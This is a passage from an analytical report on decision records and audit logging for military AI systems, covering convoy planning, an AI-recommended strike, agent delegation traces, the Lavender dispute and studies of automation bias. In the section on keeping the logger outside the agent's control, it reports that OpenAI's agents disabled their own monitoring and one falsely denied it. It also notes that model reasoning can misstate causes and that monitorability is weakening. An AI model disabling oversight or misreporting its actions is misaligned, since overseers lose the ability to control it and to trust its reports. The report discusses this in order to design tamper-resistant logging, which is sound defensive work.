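| Independence of human judgement | Whether a person changed the result, who, when and why | Overrides become so routine that nobody notices them |
| Temporal evidence | Times, sequence numbers, codes that expose later changes | The outcome becomes known long after the decision, which makes the two hard to connect |

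Every record must contain ten fields: the schema version, the decision's identifier and type, the kind of logic, the output, whether a person overrode it, the time, a sequence number, a code linking the entry to the previous one, and the level of detail. From these, a reviewer of the convoy decision would learn little more than that the planner recommended the northern road at 05:40 and nobody overrode it. A fuller record would include the age of the oldest input, five hours and forty minutes, which would have revealed that the feed was dead.

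After the system seals a record, the schema requires later findings to go in separate, linked entries. This suits the legal test because it separates what investigators learned afterwards from what the commander knew.

The schema requires a name and a reason when a person makes a decision or overrides a machine. But if a designer logs an accepted recommendation as the machine's decision, with no override, the name of the person who accepted it is optional. If a force adopted the schema, its designer should log the model's recommendation and the commander's decision on a strike as two linked events. The commander's entry would then need a name and a reason even at the lowest level of detail.

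The schema's largest omission for military use is the operational context. Solozobov considered adding organisational context but decided that logging built into software could not capture it. He is probably right, but the legal test depends on that information. The schema allows extra fields, so a force could add references to the mission order and the rules of engagement. It would also have to adapt the schema for chat assistants, because Solozobov excludes AI that produces open-ended output. He evaluated the schema using published benchmarks and estimates, so nobody yet knows how well it would work in a headquarters.

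### Replaying a decision and judging it

Solozobov argues that many existing logs hold enough to replay a decision but not to judge it. Investigators need the same model and inputs for a replay, but to judge the process they need to know whether the right data was available, whether the model suited the task, and whether the conditions for human intervention were met. In the fraud example, replaying the payment produces a score of 0.72 and lets it through again, but doesn't show why the bank chose 0.75 as the threshold for that kind of payment.

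Replay can still help with judgement. An investigator could add the bridge closure to the saved road data and run the planner again. If the northern road still came first, the dead feed did not cause the bad ranking, and the investigator would look for a fault in the planner.

A reviewer can also judge a decision without being able to replay it. For example, a lawyer with a saved copy of a chat assistant's answer can assess whether an officer should have relied on it. Designers should therefore test separately whether a record supports replay and whether it supports judgement, because a record that passes a replay test may still be useless to a lawyer.

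Even a record that passes both tests may contain false data. Solozobov notes that a trace faithfully records the data the system received, which may differ from what it should have received. If the engineers' feed had kept reporting the bridge as open every minute, the planner's data would have looked fresh. Only an independent source, such as the engineers' own log, could have revealed the error.

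Systems differ in how much of this evidence they produce automatically. Solozobov judges that software that follows fixed rules fills five of the schema's six groups without extra work, a machine-learning model with human oversight fills only one, and systems in which several agents delegate work to one another fill none. These are one researcher's judgements, but they suggest that a force buying a targeting tool should specify the record in the contract rather than expect it as a by-product.

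### What agent traces leave out

Agents often produce long traces, but these mainly help developers find faults. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers, manuals and other documents about agents. Of these, 40 clearly described the agent's use of tools and 37 clearly described some form of monitoring or trace. Only 17 clearly described the limits of the agent's authority, and only 6 clearly placed a check before a consequential action. One person did the main coding of the documents. Developers may also have controls they have not published, so the figures cover only what outsiders can see. A military customer may be able to obtain more.

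Suppose an agent emails a convoy schedule to an allied liaison office. A trace made for debugging would show the message, the attachment, the time and the mail server's acceptance. A developer needs little more to fix a failed message. An investigator looking into a leak needs to know who authorised the release to that ally and under which rule, and the trace may record neither.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* argues that recording only the account that acted is insufficient. Its design also stores the specific policy clauses behind each decision to allow or block an action. A reviewer can apply the saved clauses to the saved request and check that they produce the same decision, even though the agent might behave differently if rerun. The record of the liaison officer's email would then include the rule that was applied, and investigators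 could question whoever wrote it.

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) proposes that agents record the relevant state of the world at each decision point, the options they considered and took, their justifications and the observed results. It acknowledges that "relevant" is hard to define, because the person demanding an explanation may care about facts that the agent's designers did not think to save. Designers can reduce this problem by starting from the reviewer's questions, although some questions will emerge only after an incident.

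### A strike at 02:47

A scenario described in The Cove is a good test of a decision record. At 02:47, an AI model supplied by a coalition partner recommends a strike with a confidence of 0.94. The target is one of seven on a list that changes as the operation develops. Partner intelligence staff, none of whom the Australian commander has met, have spent sixteen hours working out the target's habits. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and the Legal Officer has thirty of those to give advice.

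The commander asks the Legal Officer whether they are working to the partner's standard or Australia's, and the Legal Officer answers after two seconds. The commander then asks the partner's intelligence staff a question and authorises the strike. The strike is "clean" and the collateral damage estimate proves correct, but the commander thinks about it for six months.

The article never gives the Legal Officer's answer, so its readers cannot tell which standard governed the strike. A reviewer working from an incomplete record would have the same problem. The table gives a possible record and shows what a reviewer would lose without each field. Entries marked with an asterisk were invented to complete the example.

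| Field | Entry | Question left open if the field is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sources used | Sixteen hours of partner observation; last image at 02:31* | How recent was the evidence about the target? |
| Sources available but unused | Australian drone footage from 02:40, unopened* | Did the commander make reasonable use of the available information? |
| Model version | Partner model 4.2, installed two days earlier* | Was this the version that Australian lawyers had reviewed? |
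| Output | Strike recommended, confidence 0.94 | What did the system tell the commander? |
| Meaning of the score | Probability that the person is the one on the list; last checked on daytime images* | How much weight did 0.94 deserve at night? |
| Legal advice | "Australian rules apply", at 02:47:40* | Which country's standard did the commander follow? |
| Check with partner staff | Asked whether civilians had entered since midnight; "none seen"* | What did the commander do to verify the recommendation? |
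| Decision | Named commander authorised the strike at 02:48:20, with a spoken reason* | Who decided, when, and why? |
| Mission | Stop rocket attacks on a coalition base* | What military advantage did the commander anticipate? |
| Authority and rules of engagement | Delegation to this post; Australian rules, version in force that night* | Could this commander lawfully order the strike? |
| Time available | Ninety seconds; target about to enter a crowded street* | Was the haste unavoidable, or did someone choose it? |
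| Collateral damage estimate | No more than one civilian injured* | What civilian harm did the commander expect? |
| Known data gaps | No view of the rear courtyard* | Did the commander know what the estimate left out? |
| Approved conditions | Legal review covers model 4.1 only* | Should the unit have been using this version at all? |

A reviewer can answer some questions only by comparing two fields. The record lists version 4.2 of the model but a legal review of version 4.1. If either entry were missing, a reviewer would not see the mismatch. The mismatch would not make the strike unlawful, because the commander could have had good independent reasons for it. The Cove describes it as an open question whether an updated decision-support system needs a new legal review. But a reviewer would want to know why nobody had told the commander about the mismatch.

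A reviewer cannot use a confidence score without knowing what it measures. It might be the probability that the person is the one on the list, that the object is a vehicle, or that the behaviour matches a pattern. None of these is the probability that no civilians are nearby. A score of 0.94 means that the model is right 94 times in a hundred only if someone has calibrated the model by comparing its scores with known results in similar conditions.

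Even calibrated scores can make a whole list look more reliable than it is. If all seven targets had a score of 0.94 and the errors were independent, the chance that every identification was correct would be 0.94 to the seventh power, or about 65 percent, leaving about a 35 percent chance of at least one mistake. A commander who looks at each recommendation separately might not realise this, and a reviewer could not calculate it without the records for the other six targets.

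The unopened drone footage could decide the case under the broader view of available information. If the footage showed children in the courtyard and someone could have opened it in ten seconds, the commander could still be faulted for not making reasonable use of it, despite the clean result. If opening it required a password from another headquarters, the commander could hardly have used it within ninety seconds. The record should therefore show that the footage existed and how accessible it was.

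The Cove proposes an after-action record for AI-recommended strikes that would list the model, the confidence, the evidence of verification and any concern about the training data. This would cover several questions in the table, but not which rules of engagement applied, what civilian harm the commander expected or why there were only ninety seconds. The article suggests documenting the legal advice separately, so a reviewer would have to combine at least two sets of papers.

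The commander could not type fourteen entries in ninety seconds, but would only have to give a reason in one spoken sentence. Software can attach the mission, authority, rules, model version and approved conditions automatically, because they all exist before 02:47. A recording of the two radio channels would capture the advice and the check with partner staff.

### Recording everything or the minimum

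*Record Sufficiency* (2026) argues that a reader should be able to understand a decision from a single record made when the decision was issued. It contrasts this with reviewability, an approach by Cobbe, Lee and Singh in which each stage from commissioning to investigation has its own suitable records, so reviewers generally have to collect evidence from several stages. The single record is safer for the 02:47 strike because half the evidence belongs to another country, which might later refuse to share it. Reviewability works better for finding out why the force bought the model or failed to review its update.

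The argument for recording everything is that nobody knows in advance which detail will matter, and an investigator can ignore surplus data but cannot recover a screen that was never recorded. Shi and DiFranzo reply that full traces can expose private material to people who do not need it, and that even a large record may not show who authorised an action. In a military system, a larger archive is also a more valuable target for spies.

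Storage is a weak reason to keep text records short. Solozobov estimates 200 to 500 bytes for a minimal record and 5 to 20 kilobytes for a full one. At the upper figure, full records for all 2,000 of the Iran strikes would total about 40 megabytes, less than many short videos. Imagery and screen recordings need far more space, and a remote unit may struggle to send them. The attention of the people making the decision is the scarcest resource, so software should automatically record everything it can without their help.

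Solozobov recommends minimal records for routine decisions and fuller ones where the risk is high, the model's confidence is low or an alert appears. Risk is a sensible trigger, and low confidence is a useful reason to add detail. However, high confidence should never be a reason to record less, because confident errors cause the kind of incident that people will investigate. The 02:47 recommendation had a confidence of 0.94, so it might not have triggered a fuller record on confidence alone.

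A practical rule is to set the level of detail before use, based on the worst harm a wrong decision could plausibly cause and whether anyone could undo it. For an easily corrected office summary, the ten compulsory fields and a saved copy of the text may be enough. For a decision that could waste scarce supplies or put people in danger, such as the convoy's route, the record should also include the inputs, configuration, warnings, known data gaps and the name of the person who accepted the advice. A decision to use force or detain someone needs all five groups in full, including alternatives, unused sources and the state of the screen.

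Events such as an override, a warning, the use of partner data that the force cannot inspect, or use outside the approved conditions should automatically raise a decision's recording level. The system has to hold the fuller data briefly for every decision, because it cannot capture a screen after it has changed. For an agent, the level should depend on the most consequential tool it can use. If it can send messages outside the unit, the system should keep the fuller record from the start of the session, because an instruction in the first minute may explain an email sent an hour later.

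## Recording what the AI system did

Software has to supply most of a decision record, but no single program holds all the information. Suppose the fuel convoy's unit later connects its route planner to a language-model assistant. At 05:12 an officer asks the assistant to plan a delivery of medical supplies to the forward base by noon and to send the schedule to an allied liaison office. The assistant searches the engineers' reports, gives the results to a language model, runs the route planner and drafts a schedule. Another program checks whether the ally may receive the schedule. The officer approves the draft, and the mail system sends it at 05:19.

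The request passes through seven points, and each needs its own entry.

| Point | What happens | What the entry should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Data feed | A report arrives at 04:50 that the northern bridge is closed to heavy trucks | The report, its source, when the engineers saw the damage and when the report arrived |
| Search or retrieval | The assistant finds four passages about the two roads | The search terms, the passages in order, the version of each document |
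| Model call | A language model reads the passages and prepares a request for the planner | Everything the model received, its version and settings, its full reply |
| Tool call | The route planner ranks the roads | The values the planner received, and its result or error |
| Policy check | A program tests whether this ally may see the schedule | The rule and its version, the facts it tested, the result |
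| Display | The officer sees a one-page draft | The page as it appeared, including warnings and any text hidden behind a button |
| Onward message | The mail system sends the schedule | The text, attachments and recipients, and the mail system's own reference number |

A log that records only incoming reports doesn't show whether a silent data feed has stopped or has nothing to report. The receiving program should therefore write an entry at a fixed interval, perhaps every minute, giving the time of the last report. The policy check should record the messages it allows as well as those it blocks, because anyone investigating a leak will be looking for a message it allowed.

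### Joining the entries

A reviewer can join these entries from different systems using their correlation identifier, a long random code that the assistant creates when the officer submits the request. Each program then copies the code into its own entry and passes it to the next program with the data.

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, recommends that each entry also contain the step's number and the identifier of the earlier step whose output it used. This matters when steps run in parallel. If the assistant runs the planner twice, once for heavy trucks and once for light ones, a single code shows that both rankings belong to the request, but not which one the schedule used.

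The retrieval entry should link to the bridge report in the data feed by recording the report's own identifier and version. The report cannot carry this request's code because it arrived 22 minutes before the officer made the request, and many other requests may use it.

Suppose the route planner is an old program with no field for the code. Its log shows two rankings at 05:14, both under the assistant's account, because another officer was also planning a convoy. An investigator could try to match them by time and destination, but would be guessing if both convoys were going to the same base. Engineers can avoid the problem by wrapping the old planner in a small program that records each call and reply with the right code.

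In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026) simulated the effect of missing links with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. They set the share of entries with a trace identifier, a common type of correlation identifier, at 60 to 80 percent. When an agent worked with several tools in parallel, the entries for one job typically split into 35 unconnected groups, and grouping by trace identifier recovered a median of only 6 percent of a job's entries. The median was 100 percent in a simulation where several agents shared one connected trace, which Mishra and Sharad attribute to how they set it up. These figures don't come from a real organisation's logs, but they show how badly a record can break up even when most of its entries have a trace identifier.

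The record should show when a code is missing. In Mishra and Sharad's design, the recording program marks such an entry as "unbound", so a reviewer can tell an action with no known authority from one that nobody recorded. The unit could also set an alert for unbound entries and repair the link before an investigation needs it.

### What to save at the time

The configuration can change between the decision and the review. Ojewale and colleagues recommend treating a model's instructions, search indexes, tool descriptions and safety policies as versioned assets, with a record of who changed each one and when. An entry then needs only a version number for each, provided the force keeps the old versions. If a contractor had added "prefer the shortest road" to the assistant's standing instructions two days before the decision, a reviewer could find the wording and who added it.

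The system should save the retrieved passages themselves, not just a link to the document, because engineers may later revise the document or rebuild the index so that the same search returns different passages. Mahale also allows an entry to contain a cryptographic hash of the content, as long as the content itself remains available elsewhere. A hash is a short code computed from the content, and it changes if the content changes.

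Suppose the draft schedule wrongly lists the northern bridge as open. If the saved passage from the engineers' report also lists it as open, the report was wrong. If the passage lists the bridge as closed to heavy trucks but the model's reply omits this, the model misread the passage. If the reply included the restriction but the officer's page cut it off, the display was at fault. To tell these cases apart, a reviewer needs the exact passage, the model's full reply and the page as the officer saw it.

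Software often crops or shrinks an image before a vision model processes it, so the original may show a vehicle much more clearly than the version the model received. The record should include both versions, or the original and the exact steps that produced the smaller one.

### Why a rerun may give a different answer

Rerunning a language model on a stored request is an unreliable way to recover its original reply, although storing only the request would save space. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same request should produce the same reply.

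In practice, running the same prompt again often does not produce the same reply, even at temperature zero. Mahale cites a test in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different replies. The replies first differed at the 103rd token.

The cause was batching. A server processes requests from many users together in batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. Computers round their results, so the order affects the last digits. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference this small can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the reply then builds on different text. With software that gives the same result for any batch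 size, all 1,000 replies matched. Even then, a different processor or software version can change the reply.

Suppliers can also update a hosted model without changing its name. NSPM-11 directs agencies to prevent unapproved material changes, but a supplier might not consider new server software a material change. In other cases, the old model may be unavailable because the force has changed suppliers.

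The force therefore has to store the reply itself. A different answer on a later rerun is not evidence that someone altered the log. Reruns are more useful for checking whether an answer was typical. If 95 of 100 reruns recommend the northern road, the officer received the model's usual advice. If only three do, the advice was unusual, and the unit should ask why its assistant is so inconsistent.

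### Agents and delegated authority

An agent may take hundreds of steps to carry out one instruction, and a correlation identifier for each run of the software does not show under whose authority the agent took them. Mishra and Sharad use the term "delegation" for the authority that a person or program gives an agent for a job. A delegation can last through many runs, and one agent can work under several delegations at once.

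Suppose the officer gives an agent two jobs: to plan the unit's convoy, and to prepare a road summary that it may send to the ally. The log shows six actions, including reading the engineers' reports and sending an email. There are 62 ways to divide the six actions between the jobs so that each job has at least one. If no field names the job, the log is consistent with all of them. File names and times would make many of them unlikely, but both jobs could have required the agent to read the engineers' reports. An investigator would need to know which job the email belonged to, because the officer had approved sending material to the ally only for the road summary.

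Mishra and Sharad prove that if any log leaves out the delegation, no analysis of that log alone can establish with certainty which delegation each action belonged to, because the log would look the same in every case. Mahale describes this as a result about the scope of such logs, not a barrier. The simple remedy is to record the delegation when the action happens. A session identifier is a poor substitute, since an agent that retries a failed job may start several sessions.

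Agents also pass authority to one another. The officer's agent might create a second agent to search for road reports, and the second might create a third to translate them. Each new delegation should have its own identifier and a link to its parent, so that a reviewer can retrieve everything that followed from the officer's instruction. The record should also state which permissions the new agent inherited and when they expire. If the officer goes off duty at 08:00 and the agent emails a revised schedule at 10:00, a reviewer needs to know whether the agent's permission had lapsed, passed to the next officer or required renewal.

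The Singapore Consensus cites work by the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, which argues that an agent should identify itself and show on whose behalf it is working, rather than act as if it were the user. Otherwise, if an officer's agent opened 300 files in four minutes, the security log would show that the officer opened them, and the officer might have to prove that an agent did it.

Delegation records can also show when an agent goes beyond the original request. In an example from Mishra and Sharad, a user asks an agent to summarise quarterly sales. The agent reads the sales figures, searches customer records, opens a table of employees' pay and then posts a detailed breakdown to a large chat channel. Separate logs would show four unrelated actions. A shared delegation identifier links them, so a reviewer can see that the agent moved beyond sales data without new approval. The record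 cannot show whether the cause was a vague instruction, a model error or text that an attacker had hidden in a document.

Agents that share a task often communicate through common notes. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* that one agent's actions become another's observations, so small errors can spread through the group. One agent might shorten "closed to heavy trucks" to "closed", and a planning agent might then reject the road for an ambulance. To trace the mistake, a reviewer needs a log entry for each time an agent reads or writes to the notes, showing which agent it was and which version of the text it read or wrote.

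Developers have not agreed on a standard format for such records. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing agents, lists shared formats and records of work by multiple agents among the open problems. The Singapore Consensus gives responsibility for keeping the trail coherent to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that assigns work to the agents. In a military system with several contractors, the force should name that operator in its contracts, or each company may assume another is responsible.

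The extra data is small. In a test that produced about 70,000 entries, Mishra and Sharad's system increased the average entry by 247 bytes, from 341 to 588. It delayed 95 percent of tool calls by less than 0.3 milliseconds. Mishra and Sharad expect more overhead in a large organisation.

### Keeping the logger outside the agent's control

An agent that can edit files and settings may also be able to edit its own log or turn it off. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine tasks, and that one of them then falsely denied it. An agent could do this without a hostile goal, for example by deleting old logs when told to free up disk space.

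Mishra and Sharad place the recording program in a gateway between the agent and its tools. Whenever the agent calls a tool, the gateway records the time, the tool, the user and the delegation. It uses separate fields for any labels the agent supplies and treats those labels as unverified. This works only if the agent has no permission to change the gateway, its settings or its log.

A gateway records only the traffic that passes through it. If the agent can reach the mail server by another route, the gateway's log may look complete when it is not. Network rules should block such routes, and the mail server should keep its own log for comparison. The Singapore Consensus also notes that logs attract attackers, because they may contain sensitive inputs, so the gateway's log needs at least as much protection as the data the agent handles.

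### The model's own account

The day after the delivery, an investigator could ask the assistant why it recommended the northern road. The assistant would write a new answer from the conversation and whatever else the investigator supplied. It normally has no record of the calculations that produced the original recommendation, so it may give a plausible reason that had no effect on that recommendation. Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish such narratives from explanations that give testable evidence of why an agent acted.

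Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This visible reasoning is better evidence than a later explanation, because it existed before the recommendation and may have influenced it. But it can leave out something that affected the answer or include a reason that did not. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found in its testing that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

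The Singapore Consensus advises developers to record how an agent divided up its goal and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. Designers should save this material, label it as the model's output, and note whether the supplier provided the full reasoning or only a summary. An investigator can use it as a lead. For example, if the assistant's reasoning cites a report that the northern road was dry, the retrieval entry would show whether the assistant received that report. If it did, rerunning the model many times without the report would test whether the report affected the model's output.

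### Saving the record before acting

Programs often hold new entries in fast memory and copy them to permanent storage later. If the mail system sends the schedule at 05:19 and the assistant's server loses power before it copies the entry, the ally has the schedule but the assistant's log has no record of it. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* explains that if an action can proceed before any record of it reaches permanent storage, no software can guarantee that the record will survive an immediate crash.

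The paper describes a prototype that checks requests against a policy and returns a signed receipt for each decision. The receipt shows whether the record is in permanent storage or only in memory. On an Apple computer with four parallel workers, checking the policy alone took about one microsecond. Creating a signed record in memory raised the median time to 142 microseconds, and the system could handle about 27,000 requests a second. Waiting for permanent storage took 16 milliseconds and limited the system to about 242 requests a second. Adding workers did not help, because the system writes records one at a time to keep them in order. The median wait grew from about 4 milliseconds with one worker to 32 with eight.

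An officer would not notice a 16-millisecond wait. Waiting at all seven points would take the assistant about a tenth of a second, much less than a language model usually takes to reply. It therefore makes sense to wait before any action that leaves the unit or that nobody can undo. A system that detects thousands of objects a second in drone video could not wait for each detection, but it could wait when an analyst confirms a target. The prototype ran one simple policy on one computer, so designers should repeat the measurement on their own equipment.

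For an important action, such as sending an email, the system should write one entry before the attempt and another with the result. If it crashes in between, a reviewer will find an attempt without a result and know to check the mail server. If a program repeats a request after a crash, the prototype returns the original decision without creating a second record that a reviewer could mistake for a new decision.

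The prototype stops if it cannot write a record. That is reasonable when a system is emailing an ally, but not when it is defending a ship against an incoming missile. Designers should decide in advance which actions may continue without a stored record, and the system should mark those actions clearly once recording resumes. Permanent storage protects records only against a crash or power failure, not against the loss of the computer.

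### Finding which step caused the outcome

Causal attribution methods try to find which step affected the outcome of a recorded task by rerunning the task with one step changed and comparing the outcomes. Mahale tests two versions of this method on an artificial task with four steps, each of which produces a 0 or a 1. The first and third steps are irrelevant, the second is a search and the fourth is a tool call. The tool call copies the search result 90 percent of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the search result and the tool result. In the recorded run both were 1, so the outcome was 1.

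The investigator replaces one step's result with a new random one, and can then rerun the later steps with either new random numbers or those from the recorded run.

| Step changed | Average effect with new random choices | Average effect with the recorded random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant step before the search | −0.50 | 0 |
| Search | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Irrelevant step after the search | −0.05 | 0 |
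| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When a rerun uses new random choices, the irrelevant step before the search appears exactly as important as the search, because the rerun also draws a new search result. Reusing the recorded random numbers prevents this error.

It can still miss a real cause. In about one run in ten, the tool call reverses the search result. If the search gives 1, the tool gives 0 and the outcome is 0.5. If the investigator changes the search to 0, the tool gives 1 and the outcome is still 0.5. The measured effect is zero even though the search affects the outcome directly. A zero is also meaningless for a step that always gives the same output for the same input, as the unit's route planner may do, because rerunning the step gives the same result. The investigator would have to change the planner's input or force it to return the other road.

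Different methods can also attribute a failure to different steps. Shah's earlier method identifies the point at which the outcome became inevitable. In 60 runs of Mahale's task, it always identified the tool call, while Mahale's method identified the search in 52. Both answers are defensible. For the convoy, one method might identify the planner that ranked the roads and the other the search that missed the bridge report. An investigator should explain which question a method answers before anyone uses the result to assign blame.

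These methods need more than an ordinary log. The record must include the source of every random choice, the model and server software, and any outside data with the time the system read it. Each tool also needs a label showing whether it is safe to run again, because an investigator can safely repeat a database search but not an email to an ally or the release of a weapon. Recording the source of randomness takes almost no extra resources if engineers plan for it, but they cannot add it afterwards. Saving the probabilities of all possible tokens takes the most resources, and leaving them out makes some estimates less precise.

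An investigator should first rerun the task unchanged to see how much the outcome varies, and disregard any effect smaller than that variation. Changing one step at a time can miss a failure that requires two causes, such as a failed feed and a hidden warning.

Mahale tested the methods only on artificial tasks and published a plan for a live experiment but did not run it. The work was a response to the EU AI Act. The Act's logging duties for the high-risk uses it lists will apply from December 2027, after a postponement in July 2026. A force that runs its own models could begin recording the necessary data now. One that uses a supplier's hosted model will probably have to require the data in its contract. Until someone has tested these methods on real systems, investigators should use their results to decide what to examine next, and not rely on them alone to find a person or a company at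 fault.

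## Recording what the human decided

A log entry that records only an approval shows that someone using the account pressed a button, but a reviewer cannot tell from it whether the analyst exercised judgement. For example, two intelligence analysts might each approve an AI system's recommendation to treat a warehouse as an ammunition store. One spends six minutes comparing the latest drone image with one from the previous week and telephones a colleague about a truck. The other is clearing a queue before the end of a shift and reads only the headline. Both log entries would contain a name, a target number and "approved, 14:06:32".

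The hurried analyst provided "nominal human control", a term Boardman and McNeish discuss in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. It describes a person whose role exists mainly to satisfy a policy or to take the blame when something goes wrong, and who has little real influence on the result. Drawing on earlier NATO research, they list six conditions for real control: freedom to choose, the ability to change what the system does, enough time, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict its behaviour. An analyst can have all six and still not pay attention, so reviewers need evidence of the analyst's work as well as of the conditions.

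### Evidence of judgement

A saved view of the screen shows what an analyst could have seen, and a list of the source material they opened narrows down what they checked. If the analyst never opened a drone image, they did not examine it at that workstation, although a colleague may have described it to them. Opening a file does not prove that anyone read it, so these logs are better evidence that a check was missed than that one was made.

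The time between opening the evidence and approving a target can also help reviewers judge whether the analyst read it. Three intelligence reports of 300 words each take more than three and a half minutes to read at 250 words a minute. An analyst who opens all three and approves the target 20 seconds later has not read them properly, unless they saw them earlier. A long interval is weaker evidence, because the analyst may have been on the phone. The record should also link to earlier sessions on the same target, or an analyst who read the reports earlier will look careless for approving it quickly.

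To judge which alternatives an analyst considered, a reviewer has to know which ones the system showed. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes automation bias from what it calls a triage trap. In automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine ranks highest. In a triage trap, the software filters out the competing possibilities and presents a single "best" target. The commander's clicks could look identical in both situations, so the system should save the candidates it discarded and the rule that removed them.

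A written or spoken reason helps reviewers if it contains a fact they can check. "Two trucks unloaded crates here on Tuesday, and the guard post is new" refers to particular images, and reviewers can use the log to check whether the analyst had opened them. "Concur with system" would fit any target. If the same sentence appears under 60 different targets, the analyst probably pasted it.

Rejections show that the analyst did not approve everything, but a rejection can be a mistake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected a correct identification from the ship's combat system. The record should therefore include the reason for each rejection and, where possible, what later turned out to be true.

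The final entry usually has one name on it, so a contested decision will look unanimous unless the record also includes the dissent. If a junior analyst objected that the crates held food, for example, the record should contain the objection, the name of whoever overruled it and that person's answer.

Some failures leave no recorded decision to review. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes errors of omission, in which leaders fail to act because the system made no recommendation. If an analyst watched a video feed for an hour and missed a launcher that the software had not marked, a reviewer would need the feed and a record of what the analyst saw on screen.

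### The dispute over Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. In the extract published by Longreads (2024), a source describes officers as a "rubber stamp" who spent about 20 seconds checking each target, only to confirm that the person was male. According to Ynetnews, the sources also said that the army approved extensive use of Lavender after a random sample suggested it was 90 percent accurate.

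The IDF rejected this account in a reply to the Guardian. It described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives. It said that its directives require analysts to examine targets independently, and that its procedures require an individual assessment of each strike's expected military advantage and civilian harm. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the original report's claim that operators had only seconds to decide is probably incorrect.

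Much of the IDF's reply concerns what its directives require, while the unnamed officers describe what people did. Both accounts could be accurate if analysts ignored the directives.

The figure of 20 seconds is also ambiguous. A final check of 20 seconds might be reasonable if another analyst had spent two hours on the same person the day before, but if nobody had examined that person earlier, those 20 seconds were the entire human review. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) rightly asks whether analysts did further work on each recommendation before it went to the staff who handled the strike.

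Staffing records could give an early indication of how much time analysts had for each review. Reviewing all 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly recommended would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, which ten analysts could finish in three days. At 20 minutes each it would take more than 12,000 hours, and duty rosters would show whether the IDF had enough analysts for that. What the analysts checked also matters. If the 90 percent accuracy figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 entries would be wrong, and checking the target's sex could catch only the women among them.

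Decision records could settle most of the dispute. For each approved target, an investigator would need the intelligence on the person, every analyst who worked on it, what each analyst opened and for how long, their reasons, and the directive in force that day. The investigator could draw 300 approvals at random. If all 300 included a genuine independent examination, then very probably fewer than 1 percent of all approvals lacked one. If 200 included only a brief final check, the officers' account would be largely right. The investigator would have to choose the sample, because the IDF could otherwise select its best files.

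*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully verify the reported claims unless the IDF gives full access to its systems. The Cove argues that the IDF's procedures were either inadequate for the pace of operations or adequate but too poorly documented to withstand independent review. In the second case, an army cannot prove that its analysts did the work, even if they did.

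### What experiments have found

In an experiment, unlike in most operations, the researcher knows the right answer and can count how often people accept wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly made some of the advice wrong.

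Across the easier trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and members of the public did so 9.0 percent of the time. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets' training may explain the gap, but the experiment cannot prove it.

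Both groups failed to switch to correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it is right. The figure probably overstates the problem because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people who had already answered correctly.

An Australian study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), found even less influence from AI. The researchers showed officer cadets 12 short films each and asked them whether to shoot the person who appeared. The person produced either a weapon or a harmless object, and the film had a correct AI label, a wrong one or none. The labels made no significant difference for the first group of 54 cadets. The researchers then blurred the films for another 27 and again found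 no significant effect, although a study of so few people could miss a moderate one.

In one set of clear films, the cadets' estimated chance of a correct decision fell from 94 percent when the person held a rifle to 32 percent when the person held a camera, perhaps because the camera had an unusual shape. The cadets often shot the person with the camera whatever the label was, so a reviewer who found a wrong label next to a wrong shot could be mistaken in blaming the label.

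*Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a more realistic setting, testing a replica of an AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky, who carried out the work with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports on it in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is one study with clear limits.

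These results weaken the common assumption that soldiers defer to machines. They do not show that soldiers check recommendations well, because soldiers could trust human analysts too much and an AI system only slightly less. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the experiments, wondered whether participants behaved differently because researchers were watching.

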